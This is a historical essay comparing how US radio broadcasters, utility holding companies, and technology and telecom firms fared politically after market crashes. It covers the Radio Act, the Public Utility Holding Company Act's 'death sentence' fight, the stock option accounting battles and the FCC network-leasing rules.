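Sales of radio equipment rose from $60 million in 1922 to $843 million in 1929, and RCA became the most famous stock of the decade. Its price rose from under $6 in 1921 to $420 in 1928 (Taylor, *RCA and the Roaring Twenties*), after which the company split each share into five. The new shares peaked at $114.75 in September 1929 and fell 98%, to $2.50, by May 1932. They were still only about $8 in late 1937 (Time, 1937), so a recovery in share prices cannot explain the broadcasters' success in 1934.

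Radio broadcasters made their most important gains before the crash. The radio law in force in the mid-1920s dated from 1912, when radio was used mostly for messages to and from ships. In 1926 a federal judge and then the Attorney General concluded that it gave the Secretary of Commerce no power to control who broadcast on which frequency. About 200 new stations went on the air, many existing ones changed frequency or raised their power, and listeners in many places could hear little but interference.

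Congress responded with the Radio Act of February 1927, which created a Federal Radio Commission to issue licences according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Act did not define this phrase, which came from railway and utility regulation. According to Goodman's *The Radio Act of 1927 as a Product of Progressivism* (2017), the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the commercial stations' trade group, publicly endorsed radio legislation, as did General Electric and the telephone company AT&T. Wallace White, one of the Act's two main authors, discussed the legislation with the NAB and with David Sarnoff of RCA. College stations and amateur broadcasters objected because they expected to lose their licences, and many did lose them.

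This seems to fit Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation to keep out competitors. But listeners also wanted a law, and hundreds wrote to Congress demanding clear reception. Some rural members of Congress thought the Act too favorable to RCA, which they accused of building a monopoly.

In 1928 the Federal Radio Commission decided what the undefined licensing standard of "public interest, convenience, or necessity" would mean. *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy* (McChesney, 1991) describes how three commissioners with close ties to commercial broadcasting drew up a new allocation of frequencies in unpublicised meetings with broadcasters and radio engineers, many of whom worked for the broadcasters. Their plan, General Order 40, reserved 40 of the 90 available channels for powerful stations, each with a nationwide channel to itself. About 600 other stations shared the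 remaining 50 at lower power, and those in the same region often had to take turns broadcasting.

Licences lasted three months, and anyone could challenge a station for its frequency when its licence expired. The commission usually divided the hours between the rivals and gave more to the one it judged worthier. A station with few hours struggled to raise money, and its lack of money then counted against it at the next challenge. The commission removed many stations this way without formally refusing to renew their licences, and by the autumn of 1929 over 100 fewer were on the air.

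Non-profit stations fell from about 200 in 1927 to less than a third of that by 1933, and by 1934 they accounted for 2% of broadcast time. NBC and its rival, the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS), together had 6.4% of stations in 1927. By 1931 they had 30%, or nearly 70% when weighted by hours and power.

The commission defended the plan in its annual report by arguing that commercial stations had to offer whatever the public wanted to make a profit, while educational and religious stations existed to spread a particular point of view. It called the educational and religious stations "propaganda" stations, though it said it meant no insult, and advised them to seek time on commercial stations. The private meetings and the result both count as evidence of capture under Carpenter and Moss's strict definition. However, the commission did have to cut the number of stations, and it gave a reason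 for its choice that did not depend on the industry's profits.

### The Wagner-Hatfield amendment

General Order 40 provoked much more opposition than the 1927 Act had. The National Committee on Education by Radio, formed in 1930, united nine educational organisations and had a grant of $200,000 over five years. Trade unions fought for their only station, WCFL in Chicago, and the Paulist Fathers, a Catholic order, fought for their station in New York. Newspapers resented competition for advertising, and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that commercial control restricted free speech.

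Many listeners disliked the advertisements too. In 1931 Henry Bellows, chief lobbyist of the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), told its members that "more people are after our scalps than in any other industry". A member of the Federal Radio Commission warned the NAB in 1932 that "an irate public" was besieging Congress. The reformers had found a sponsor in 1931 for a bill to reserve 15% of channels for non-profit stations, but it never passed.

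Supporters of non-profit radio had their best chance in 1934, when Roosevelt asked Congress to put telephone, telegraph and radio regulation under one agency. Senators Robert Wagner of New York and Henry Hatfield of West Virginia proposed an amendment that would have reserved 25% of radio channels for non-profit broadcasters. The bill's managers had added a clause requiring the new agency to study the idea and report back, so senators could vote against the amendment without openly opposing educational radio. The Senate defeated the amendment on May 15 by 42 votes to 23.

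The House held a single day of hearings on the bill, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Act of 1934*. The resulting Act created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and largely repeated the radio provisions of 1927, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Communications Act of 1934*. Commercial broadcasters kept their channels, the vague public interest standard and their exemption from the duties of a common carrier, which must serve anyone who pays. In January 1935 the FCC advised Congress against reserving channels.

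The NAB did not dictate the law. In *NAB Reports* (1934), the association complained that a section on political broadcasts would drive almost all public debate off the air, and that the bill made it too hard to appeal against the loss of a licence. RCA had lost a larger fight in 1932, when an antitrust case forced General Electric and Westinghouse to give up their shares in the company. EBSCO's *Antitrust Prosecution Forces RCA to Restructure* traces the case to RCA's control of radio patents, including those on the vacuum tubes that every set needed. RCA became independent and kept control of NBC.

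McChesney argues that commercial radio won through political power and was never the natural or popular choice. He calls the 1927 Act emergency legislation, passed with almost no discussion of what kind of broadcasting system it would create. But Goodman describes long arguments in Congress about monopoly and who should be allowed to speak, and thinks members deliberately chose orderly, respectable programming over open access. If Goodman is right, the commission's treatment of "propaganda" stations in 1928 was closer to what Congress intended than McChesney allows.

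Josh Shepperd's book *Shadow of the New Deal* disputes the idea that the reformers simply failed. According to Nieman Reports' *The Tumultuous Early History of Public Media* (2023), Shepperd shows that university broadcasters built a coalition for public broadcasting after 1934. Journalism History's *Shepperd, Shadow of the New Deal* (2023) describes this as a move from activism to advocacy that ended with the Public Broadcasting Act of 1967. The FCC had reserved part of the new FM band for non-commercial stations in 1945.

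Commercial stations also accepted some obligations. According to the bookseller Angus & Robertson's description of David Goodman's *Radio's Civic Ambition*, they always had to be seen to provide public service after 1934, which was partly why they broadcast classical concerts and debates.

These gains were real, but commercial stations kept their existing channels. Non-profit broadcasters got new frequencies that few people could yet receive, and later public money that Congress could withdraw. Wu (2025) began her review, *Josh Shepperd, Shadow of the New Deal*, on the morning the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed that money, announced it would shut down.

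### How a holding company worked

Electric utilities needed huge sums to build power stations and lines. Holding companies, whose main business was owning shares in other companies, raised much of this money. By the end of the 1920s, nine of them controlled the utilities that produced 75% of the country's electricity, according to John Riggs's account on HistoryNet.

Suppose a local utility has $100 million in assets, which it paid for with $50 million of bonds, $25 million of preferred stock and $25 million of common stock. Only the common stock carries votes, so half of it, worth $12.5 million, is enough for control. A holding company can buy that half with money raised in the same proportions, and then half of its own common stock, worth about $1.6 million, controls both companies. If a second holding company buys that stake in the same way, an investor can control all three with about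 $195,000. Each company in the chain divides the necessary stake by eight:

stake = $100 million × (1/8)ⁿ

where n is the number of companies, including the utility itself. One real group, Associated Gas & Electric, had ten layers.

The same structure multiplied both profits and losses. In the table, every company pays 5% interest on its bonds and a 6% dividend on its preferred stock, and passes the rest to common shareholders.

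| Company | Assets | Return on common stock if the utility earns $7 million | Return if it earns $5.25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local utility | $100 million | 12% | 5% |
| First holding company | $12.5 million | 32% | 4% |
| Second holding company | $1.6 million | 112% | 0% |

A 25% fall in the utility's earnings eliminates the top holding company's return. If earnings fall by a third, the second holding company receives nothing and defaults on its bonds, while the utility still pays its creditors and supplies its customers with electricity. Critics also accused the holding companies of overcharging the utilities' customers and taking profits the utilities could have reinvested. State regulators had little power over a company based in another state.

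### Insull, Smith and the publicity campaign

Samuel Insull, who controlled Chicago's electricity supply, was the best-known builder of these groups. In 1926 Frank L. Smith, chairman of the commission that regulated Illinois utilities, defeated the sitting U.S. senator in the Republican primary. Insull had given Smith's campaign $125,000 while Smith was still regulating Insull's companies, a contribution that Illinois law forbade. Time reported Insull's testimony that he had spent $237,925 on the primary, including $172,925 on the Senate nomination, chiefly for Smith.

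The gifts became national news before the general election, but Smith still won by more than 60,000 votes. The Senate refused to seat him while it investigated, and on January 19, 1928, it voted 61 to 23 that he was not entitled to the seat, according to the U.S. Senate's *The Election Case of Frank L. Smith of Illinois (1928)*. The Senate passed no law against the companies that had given him the money.

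The Senate ordered an investigation of the electric utility industry a month later. Utility lobbyists had persuaded it to give the work to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead of a Senate committee, apparently hoping for gentler treatment. The FTC spent seven years on the investigation and published more than 90 volumes.

Much of the evidence came from the industry's own files. The National Electric Light Association had campaigned nationally against publicly owned power, portraying it as un-American. Utilities bought newspaper advertising to win editors' goodwill, and their press services supplied articles that papers printed without attribution. According to one letter in the FTC's record, a survey of grade-school textbooks had found "some very harmful material" and the industry was forming a committee to deal with it.

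Few newspapers gave the hearings much attention while share prices were rising. In 1932 Insull's main holding company, Middle West Utilities, collapsed. The usual estimate is that 600,000 shareholders, many of them small savers who had thought utility shares safe, lost money in Insull's companies. Insull left for Europe and returned to face trial, and a Chicago jury acquitted him of fraud in November 1934. Roosevelt had attacked Insull by name in his 1932 campaign. In a speech in Portland, Oregon, broadcast nationally by radio, he also called for federal dams and condemned the utilities' publicity.

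### The fight over the "death sentence"

Roosevelt asked Congress to abolish "the evil of holding companies" in his State of the Union address in January 1935. Senator Burton Wheeler of Montana and Representative Sam Rayburn of Texas introduced a bill on February 6. The bill required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress had set up in 1934 to police the stock market. It also allowed the SEC, from January 1938, to abolish any holding company that controlled more than one geographically connected system. Opponents called this clause the "death sentence".

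Wendell Willkie, president of the holding company Commonwealth & Southern, led the industry's case in public. He accepted the rest of the bill and blamed past abuses on a few bad companies. Utilities urged shareholders to write to Congress. Beito (2018), in *New Deal Mass Surveillance*, counts more than 800,000 letters and telegrams against the bill by the end of June.

In the Senate, Democrat William Dieterich of Illinois moved to delete the clause and claimed to have Roosevelt's support. Wheeler read aloud a handwritten note in which the president said the opposite. The deletion failed 44 to 45, according to Voteview's *74th Congress > Senate > Vote 71*, although 28 Democrats supported it.

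The president had less success in the House, where the Rules Committee chairman would not allow a recorded vote on the "death sentence" clause. Counters tallied members as they walked past but took no names, so Roosevelt could not reward supporters or punish opponents. The House rejected the clause by 100 votes. The next day it replaced the Senate's bill with its own (Voteview, *74th Congress > House > Vote 72*). The encyclopedia entry *Public Utilities Holding Company Act* lists another rejection of the clause on August 1.

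| Date in 1935 | Chamber | Question | For–against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Senate | Delete the death sentence | 44–45 |
| June 11 | Senate | Pass the bill with it | 56–32 |
| July 1 | House | Restore the death sentence | 146–246 |
| July 2 | House | Replace the Senate's text | 258–147 |
| July 2 | House | Pass the bill without it | 323–81 |
| Late August | House | Accept a compromise clause | 219–142 |
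| August 24 | House | Pass the final bill | 222–112 |

Senator Hugo Black of Alabama opened hearings on the utilities' lobbying on July 12. A congressman had noticed that hundreds of telegrams against the bill came from Warren, a small town in Pennsylvania, and that most of the senders' names began with early letters of the alphabet. Four days into the hearings, the manager of the local telegraph office explained that a utility representative had written the messages, copied names from the city directory and paid to send 1,300 of them, according to *Bogus Telegrams*, a wire report in Papers Past. The representative worked for Associated Gas & Electric, which had also paid messenger boys three cents for each signature they collected. Time reported that one of the company's subsidiaries in York, Pennsylvania, had prepared about 2,000 more telegrams.

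The U.S. Senate's *Hugo Black Lobby Investigation* says that private citizens had paid for only three of some 15,000 telegrams. Willkie answered that the fakes were "an infinitesimal percentage" of the shareholders' protests. Fifteen thousand fakes would be under 2% of the 800,000 letters and telegrams, but later estimates run as high as 250,000. Even at that number, most of the messages probably came from real people.

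Estimates of the lobbying spending differ because they cover different groups. *£60,000 to Fight Bill* (Taranaki Daily News, 1935) reported that Philip Gadsden, who chaired the utility executives' lobbying committee, testified to spending of more than £60,000, or about $300,000 at the time. Howard Hopson, the head of Associated Gas & Electric, spent $1 million, according to Time. Black put the whole industry's spending at $5 million.

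Hopson dodged Black's subpoenas for weeks, and the Senate ordered his arrest. When he testified in August, senators learned that Associated Gas & Electric had paid him money it owed shareholders as dividends and had destroyed records of its lobbying.

The scandal did less to pass the law than its fame suggests. The House rejected the death sentence on August 1, two weeks after the Warren revelations. A plan from Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor who advised Roosevelt, broke the deadlock. The president had a popular tax bill held up in committee, which kept Congress in session through the August heat, and offered a compromise that let a holding company keep additional systems if they could not survive on their own. No group could have more than two layers of holding companies above an operating utility. These terms still meant that most of the large groups would be broken up. Roosevelt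 signed the Public Utility Holding Company Act on August 26.

Black's methods also provoked a reaction, and in 1936 courts curbed his committee's powers. Black had obtained the tax returns of two congressmen who opposed the death sentence, and when the telegraph company Western Union refused to open its files, the new FCC ordered it to comply. Beito thinks it plausible that staff examined five million telegrams. They did most of this after the Act had passed, while looking for Roosevelt's other critics.

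### Enforcement and repeal

The industry then fought the law in court. By early December 1935 more than 100 companies had sued, and Willkie's company refused to register. The government chose Electric Bond and Share as its test case. The SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump* explains that the SEC delayed the case until at least one of the four most conservative Supreme Court justices had retired, and asked the court to rule only on registration, the part of the law easiest to defend.

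The Supreme Court upheld the registration requirement by 6 votes to 1 in March 1938, with Black, by then a justice, taking part. Willkie's company agreed to register within hours. Willkie left it in 1940 and ran for president as the Republican nominee. During the Second World War, several groups asked the SEC to wait so they could concentrate on supplying factories, but it went ahead with the break-ups, which the Supreme Court approved in 1946. Holding companies had to dispose of 759 subsidiaries between 1938 and 1950, and by 1958 only 18 registered interstate groups remained. Electric Bond and Share finished selling its utilities in 1961.

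The local utilities stayed in business, and most remained privately owned. Household electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, were flat from 1920 to 1932 and fell by about 40% from 1933 to 1942. Roosevelt's supporters credited his policies, but new federal dams were also selling cheap power, so the Act's effect is hard to isolate.

Congress loosened the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1992 for companies that sold power wholesale, and repealed it in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The SEC had recommended conditional repeal in 1995. Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway wanted to buy utilities in distant states, had also called for repeal. Berkshire completed its purchase of the western utility PacifiCorp in March 2006. Under the regulatory sine curve theory, the rules should have loosened as soon as public attention faded, but the main restrictions lasted seventy years.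 The SEC had dismantled the companies they were aimed at long before Congress lifted them.

### Why the results differed

Having a villain helped Roosevelt campaign on utility reform but was not enough to win a majority in the House. Coffee's argument that reform lasts when the public has a clear villain seems to fit the contrast between the two industries, since the utilities had Insull and Hopson, while nobody in radio had caused a comparable scandal. But Insull's gifts to Smith were public by 1926 and brought no new law, and the House voted against the death sentence provision even after it knew about the faked telegrams.

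Investors' losses explain even less, because RCA's shareholders had lost 98% of their money by the bottom of the market. Utility investors had more reason to feel betrayed, since many had bought for safety. But their interests were divided in 1935, because a law that broke up a holding company could threaten whatever value their shares still had. The utilities found them willing to write to Congress against it.

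There is stronger evidence that the president's priorities mattered. A note from Roosevelt preceded the holding company bill's one-vote victory in the Senate, and he kept Congress in session until the House gave way. In 1934 he had asked only for a single communications agency and had not backed the Wagner-Hatfield amendment. He had some reason to avoid a fight with the broadcasters, since he relied on radio to reach voters without going through hostile newspapers, while politicians had no similar need for holding companies.

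Roosevelt's allies against the utilities were also better organised than the radio reformers. Nearly 2,000 towns and cities ran their own electricity systems, and senators such as George Norris of Nebraska had campaigned for public power for years. Robert Healy, who had led the FTC's investigation, joined the SEC and ran the review that shaped the bill. Romano's complaint that crisis laws are hasty does not fit this Act, which rested on seven years of evidence. The radio reformers had $200,000 over five years, while the radio industry sold $72 million of advertising in 1934 alone. The reformers were teachers, priests and union officials who wanted airtime for different purposes, and they needed Congress to take channels away from stations that millions of people listened to for free.

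Two cases are too few to separate the effect of a determined president from that of organised opponents, especially with an election between them. The order of events suggests that the utilities' opponents made a difference before Roosevelt did. They had the FTC inquiry under way before the crash, so the evidence and the people to draft a law were ready when he wanted one.

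## Internet and telecom companies after 2000

When internet companies' shares crashed in 2000, nobody had a case ready against them like the one the FTC had built against the utilities, and the laws they had won during the boom stayed in force. The industry did lose a long fight over stock option accounting. The new telecom carriers, which had borrowed heavily to compete with the regional telephone companies, did far worse. Many went bankrupt, and by 2005 the survivors had lost the rules that much of their business depended on.

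### How Silicon Valley organised

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Young companies with little cash used options to attract staff. Under a 1972 accounting rule, companies recorded no expense for options granted at the market price. A company that paid its staff partly in options therefore reported higher profits than one that paid the same value in cash.

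In 1993 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting rules, proposed that companies deduct the estimated value of employee stock options from their profits. Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut led the opposition. The board's chairman replied to Lieberman in August 1993 about a bill on the subject, and two other senators invited a board official to testify at a hearing, according to papers collected by the SEC Historical Society. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the proposal. The resolution had no legal force, but the board backed down that December under pressure from Congress, according to the finance magazine CFO.

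In 1995 the board adopted a rule that let companies report the value of options in a note to their accounts instead. The board wrote in the rule that it had chosen this solution to end a divisive debate, not because it thought it was the best accounting. That admission brings the case closer to Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture than most cases. The board had said what it thought the public interest required, and it moved away from that position because the affected companies campaigned against it.

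Technology executives also wanted protection from shareholder lawsuits. Their companies' share prices swung widely, and after a sharp fall, law firms often sued on investors' behalf, alleging that executives had hidden bad news. Executives complained that they had to settle weak cases because fighting them cost more. The lawyers replied that small investors had no other practical way to recover money from a company that had lied to them.

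Congress took the companies' side in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The Act required investors to state specific facts that strongly suggested deliberate or reckless deception before they could demand a company's internal documents. It also protected executives' forecasts that came with suitable warnings. President Bill Clinton vetoed it, but both chambers overrode the veto within three days.

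Tom Proulx, a co-founder of the software company Intuit, helped write three measures for California's March 1996 ballot that would have curbed the state's trial lawyers. Voters rejected all three (Los Angeles Times, *Silicon Valley's Political Myopia*). William Lerach, a leading shareholder lawyer, responded with Proposition 211 on the November ballot. It would have made it easier to sue companies for securities fraud in state courts, where the new federal limits did not apply. It would also have made executives and directors personally liable in such suits, and the Los Angeles Times (2000) credits this threat with drawing technology leaders into politics.

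Because Proposition 211 threatened executives with personal liability, each had a reason to help fight it rather than leave the work to others. Its opponents raised about $40 million, most of it from outside the technology industry. During the campaign, the Los Angeles Times estimated in *The Nerds Are Flexing Their Muscle* that technology companies had given $15 million and other businesses, including Wall Street securities firms, at least $22 million. Their combined spending set a record for a ballot measure. Voters rejected Proposition 211 by about three to one.

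John Doerr, a venture capitalist who helped lead the campaign, told Edge that he had not expected to win. He compared the campaign to starting a company, with a hired management team and a broad coalition that included banks, accountants, labour and both parties. He argued that the lawyers needed to win in only one state to do irreparable damage, so the companies would have to keep defeating them until there was a national standard. Congress set one in November 1998 by barring most large shareholder class actions under state law. The law was an early example of preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

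Doerr, John Chambers of the network equipment maker Cisco and Jim Barksdale of the browser company Netscape founded the Technology Network, or TechNet, in 1997, according to TechNet's *Our Founders*. Its members were chief executives and senior investors, and it raised money for candidates of both parties. eWeek's *The D.C. Insider* (2001) describes a group that stayed rooted in California and never had much presence in Washington.

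### Laws won during the boom

The most important law, Section 230 of the Communications Act, was enacted in February 1996, before TechNet existed. In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy removed some messages and so had acted like a publisher. The ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Two congressmen, Republican Christopher Cox and Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to reverse the ruling, and the House adopted their provision by 420 votes to 4.

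Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts on it. A person defamed by a user can sue that user but generally not the website. The section also protects services that remove material they consider objectionable. Courts soon read it broadly, and in 1997 a federal appeals court held that America Online was not liable for false posts even though the victim had complained about them.

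Online services supported Section 230, but the lopsided vote suggests that they needed little influence to get it. Congress was worried about pornography online and wanted companies to remove it. The provision passed as part of a law that also made it a crime to send indecent material to minors over the internet. The industry opposed that part, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1997.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 barred states and cities for three years from introducing taxes on internet access, such as a sales tax on a monthly subscription, but states that already taxed access could continue. It also barred taxes that treated online purchases worse than others. Online shopping was in effect tax-free because a 1992 Supreme Court decision about mail-order sales prevented states from making distant sellers collect sales tax, although people often attribute this to the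 Act.

In a third change, Congress cut the top tax rate on most long-term capital gains from 28% to 20% in 1997. The cut made speculative profits more attractive just as young internet companies were going public, according to No Labels' *What the Dot-Com Bubble Can Teach Us About AI*. But it also benefited investors outside technology, and Republicans had wanted it for years, so it is weak evidence of the technology industry's power.

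The technology industry's political donations grew quickly as share prices rose. In the first 18 months of the 1997–98 election cycle, computer companies gave $5 million to federal candidates and parties, 78% more than in the previous midterm cycle, according to Multinational Monitor. By the 2000 election, the technology sector had risen from 33rd to 8th among donor industries in four years. The Los Angeles Times, in *Technology Firms Getting Into the Spirit of (Political) Giving*, also reported that Amazon and eBay had opened lobbying offices in Washington that year.

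### The crash and the lobbying that followed

The index of the Nasdaq, the stock exchange where most technology companies traded, lost about 80% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 and took 15 years to regain its peak. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites estimates that about 200,000 people lost their jobs in Silicon Valley and that 4,800 of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies started during the boom had disappeared by mid-2003. It also reports that seven in ten 401(k) retirement accounts lost at least a fifth of their value, though the attacks of September 11, 2001 contributed to some of these losses.

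The technology industry spent $39 million on lobbying in 1998, and its spending rose every year after that, according to figures from OpenSecrets, a research group that compiles lobbying reports, cited in eWeek's *Microsoft Leads Tech Lobbying Pack*. Carlson (2006), in *Scandal Taints IT Lobby*, put the industry's total for 1998 to 2004 at about $346 million. If both counts cover the same companies, spending averaged about $51 million a year from 1999 to 2004, a period mostly after the crash began. Telephone companies reported about $366 million from 1998 to 2004.

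These figures leave out some joint lobbying. The chip maker Intel belonged to six technology trade groups and several general business groups. Such associations spent $28.6 million on lobbying in 2003, according to eWeek's *Tech Wields Its Political Clout*. That total includes the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers, which also worked on many issues other than technology.

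Campaign contributions are harder to compare before and after the crash because a new law barred the national parties from accepting "soft money", the unlimited donations that companies had been making to them, from November 2002. Any fall in company giving after that date could be due to the law as much as the crash.

The growth in lobbying also had causes besides the boom. Computer companies' lobbying spending was already rising, from $13.3 million in the first half of 1997 to $17.2 million in the first half of 1998. The Justice Department sued Microsoft for illegal monopoly in May 1998, and Multinational Monitor reported that the major companies in the dispute had all expanded their lobbying. Microsoft then spent the most in the industry each year. It was founded in 1975 and highly profitable, so the crash did little to limit what it could spend on lobbying.

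The industry also kept its access to officials. In 2001 President George W. Bush named Floyd Kvamme, a partner in Doerr's venture capital firm, to co-chair his council of advisers on science and technology.

### Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress reacted more strongly to fraud than to falling share prices. The energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001, and in April 2002 the House passed a fairly mild auditing bill 334 to 90. Accountants and business groups strongly opposed a stricter Senate bill written by Paul Sarbanes of Maryland. On June 25 the telecom company WorldCom disclosed that it had hidden $3.8 billion of costs. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97 to 0 three weeks later. The final Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed the House 423 to 3 and the Senate 99 to 0, and Bush signed it on July 30.

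The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created an overseer for auditors, required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and raised the maximum prison sentence for mail or wire fraud to 20 years. It also gave investors more time to bring fraud suits. This reversed a small part of what the companies had gained in the 1990s, but most of the 1995 limits on such suits stayed in force.

Companies lobbied over how regulators would apply the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Hochberg, Sapienza and Vissing-Jorgensen (2007), in *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, found that investors overwhelmingly wanted strict rules, while corporate insiders and business groups opposed them. The researchers used this lobbying to identify the companies the law would affect most, reasoning that insiders with the most to lose would object. In the four and a half months before the Act passed,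 shares in those companies returned about 10% more than shares in less affected companies.

This result suggests that investors expected the Act to make the companies better run. It counts against Romano's low opinion of laws passed in crises, which she applied to this Act in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2004). Both views could be partly right, since investors could have judged the Act correctly as a whole even if some of its clauses did little good. Share prices in mid-2002 were also reacting to much other news, so any estimate of the Act's effect is uncertain.

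Sarbanes-Oxley did not address stock options, and Senators John McCain and Carl Levin could not get a vote on their amendments on the subject. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will Expensing Stock Options Create New Problems?* nevertheless expected the Act's most immediate effect to be on options, because investors' anger and the fear of further legislation were already pushing companies such as Amazon and Coca-Cola to change their accounting voluntarily.

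The FASB had depended on voluntary contributions, many of them from the companies and accounting firms that its rules affected. A less noticed clause of Sarbanes-Oxley let it draw instead on a compulsory fee paid by listed companies, so it could return to the accounting rules for stock options without risking its income.

### The second fight over stock options

In April 2003 the board again proposed that companies count options as an expense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Accounting Reform After Enron*. Opinion had shifted since 1994. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, had told Congress in 2002 that option grants "perversely created incentives to artificially inflate reported earnings". Executives with options could become rich by keeping the share price up long enough to sell.

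Technology companies replied that reporting options as a cost would discourage them from granting options to ordinary staff and make it harder to hire. They also said that nobody could value the options accurately, since employees cannot sell them and usually lose them when they leave. The rule's supporters answered that accountants already estimated uncertain costs, such as pensions, and that an estimate of zero was certainly wrong.

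In March 2003, two California representatives, Democrat Anna Eshoo and Republican David Dreier, introduced a bill to block for three years any new rule on accounting for stock options. *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?* (Bischof, Daske and Sextroh, 2018) quotes Dreier as saying, "This is a public policy issue." The bill never came to a vote. That spring, shareholder activists filed 72 proposals for votes at company meetings on counting options as an expense, and newspapers gave more attention to executives whose pay stayed high while profits fell.

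In November 2003 Richard Baker, a Louisiana Republican, introduced a replacement. It required companies to expense options for their five highest-paid executives and exempted everyone else's. Even the part that applied to executives was weaker than it looked, because the bill told companies to assume that their share price would never fluctuate. An option's value comes mostly from the chance that the price will rise. Ignoring interest and dividends, the standard Black–Scholes formula values an option to buy a share at its current price as

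value = S × [2N(σ√T / 2) − 1]

where S is the share price, T is the number of years the option lasts, σ is the yearly volatility of the price, and N gives the probability that a normally distributed variable falls below a given number. Take a four-year option on a $20 share with a volatility of 50%, a plausible figure for a technology company at the time. N(0.5) is about 0.69, so the option is worth about $7.66. If σ is zero, N(0) is exactly one half and the option is worth nothing. A company that granted its executives ten million such options would report a cost of either $77 million or zero. Ciccotello, Grant and Wilder (2005), in *Finance, Politics, and the Accounting for Stock Options*, made the same objection, pointing out that companies normally set the purchase price at or above the market price, where the bill's assumption makes the expense zero.

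The House passed the bill to overrule the accounting board on stock option expensing by 312 votes to 111 on July 20, 2004. Republicans voted 197 to 22 in favour and Democrats 115 to 88, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 397*. Mark (2004) reported strong support from the technology industry in *House Votes to Block Stock Option Expensing*. Michael Oxley, who co-wrote the 2002 fraud law that had strengthened the board, managed the debate, according to the Congressional Record.

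In 2007, David Farber, Marilyn Johnson and Kathy Petroni studied the campaign contributions connected with this vote, using the option costs and political action committees of 400 companies. Bischof and colleagues report that the study found companies gave more when the accounting change would cost them more, and cite it as evidence that politicians with ties to the affected companies were more likely to support such bills. This fits Stigler's account, in which politicians supply what donors want. But companies also give to politicians who already agree with them, and a link between money and votes doesn't show which explanation is right.

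Bischof and colleagues tried to separate the effect of donations from that of ideology by comparing the two bills. The companies' stake was much the same in both, so if donations explained everything, the same kinds of representatives should have supported each bill. But Baker's bill allowed top executives' options to be expensed, which liberals who disliked high executive pay could support. The representatives who co-sponsored only Baker's bill had about the same ties to industry as the earlier sponsors but were significantly more liberal. Donations may therefore help to explain who was sympathetic to the industry, but widening the coalition required a concession on executive pay.

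The Senate referred the *Stock Option Accounting Reform Act* (2004) to its Banking Committee on September 7, 2004. The committee's chairman, Richard Shelby of Alabama, opposed overruling the accounting board, and the committee never acted on the bill. The board issued its stock option rule that December, and most large companies began to apply it in 2006.

The new rule covered options that employees already held but had not yet earned the right to use, so many companies reduced its effect by letting employees use those options sooner. Balsam, Reitenga and Yin (2008), in *Option Acceleration in Response to SFAS No. 123(R)*, counted 958 companies that did so by the end of February 2006, avoiding an average of $11.3 million each. The industry's victory in 1994 had given it more than a decade of favourable accounting, including the whole boom, and it lost the argument only after its crash.

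### The telecom carriers and the network-access rules

Local telephone service was still close to a monopoly in 1996. A court settlement had broken up the old AT&T in 1984, leaving seven regional companies that owned the wires into nearly every home and business. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let them sell long-distance calls in their own regions once they had opened their local networks to competitors. By 2000 mergers had reduced the seven to Verizon, SBC, BellSouth and Qwest.

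A competitor could lease parts of a regional company's network, such as the wire to a customer's home or the switch that routes calls. The FCC based the rent on what each part would cost in an efficient modern network, rather than on what the regional company had spent. For example, if a line and its share of a switch cost the regional company $25 a month according to its books but would cost $17 in an efficient network, the competitor paid $17. A competitor could lease every part, put its own name on the bill and serve a home without owning any local equipment, an arrangement known as "the platform".

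Some challengers, such as XO, borrowed billions to lay their own fibre in cities and leased only the last stretch of wire. Others, such as Covad and NorthPoint, leased ordinary telephone lines and sold fast internet connections over them. The long-distance companies AT&T and WorldCom, which owned MCI, used the platform to offer local calls.

The carriers had built far more capacity than customers wanted, and when lenders stopped financing them, many could not pay their debts. NorthPoint went bankrupt in January 2001, Covad in August 2001, and XO in June 2002. WorldCom, with $107 billion in assets, followed in July 2002 in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

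Meanwhile the regional companies were trying to end the leasing rules. They argued that cheap leasing discouraged investment, because a competitor that could rent a network had no reason to build one, and an owner who had to share a new network gained less from building it. The challengers answered that nobody could afford to duplicate the wires into every home, so without leasing most customers would have no choice of supplier. In February 2002 the House voted 273 to 157 for a bill, backed by the regional companies, that would have freed their high-speed internet lines from most sharing duties. The Senate did not pass it, but the companies did better with the courts and the FCC.

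| Date | Decision | Result for challengers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2002 | The Supreme Court upholds the FCC's pricing method, but an appeals court rejects its list of parts to share | Rents stay low, but access is in doubt |
| February 2003 | The FCC exempts most new fibre to homes, phases out the sharing of a line between a phone company and an internet provider, and leaves switches to the states | Cheap access for internet service shrinks, but the platform survives |
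| March 2004 | The appeals court strikes down the handover to the states | The platform loses its legal basis |
| June 2004 | The Bush administration declines to ask the Supreme Court to review that ruling | The challengers lose their main government ally |
| December 2004 | The FCC ends the leasing of switches for homes and small businesses | Competitors have about a year from March 2005 to leave the platform |
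| August 2005 | The FCC ends phone companies' duty to sell high-speed lines to independent internet providers | Providers must negotiate access |

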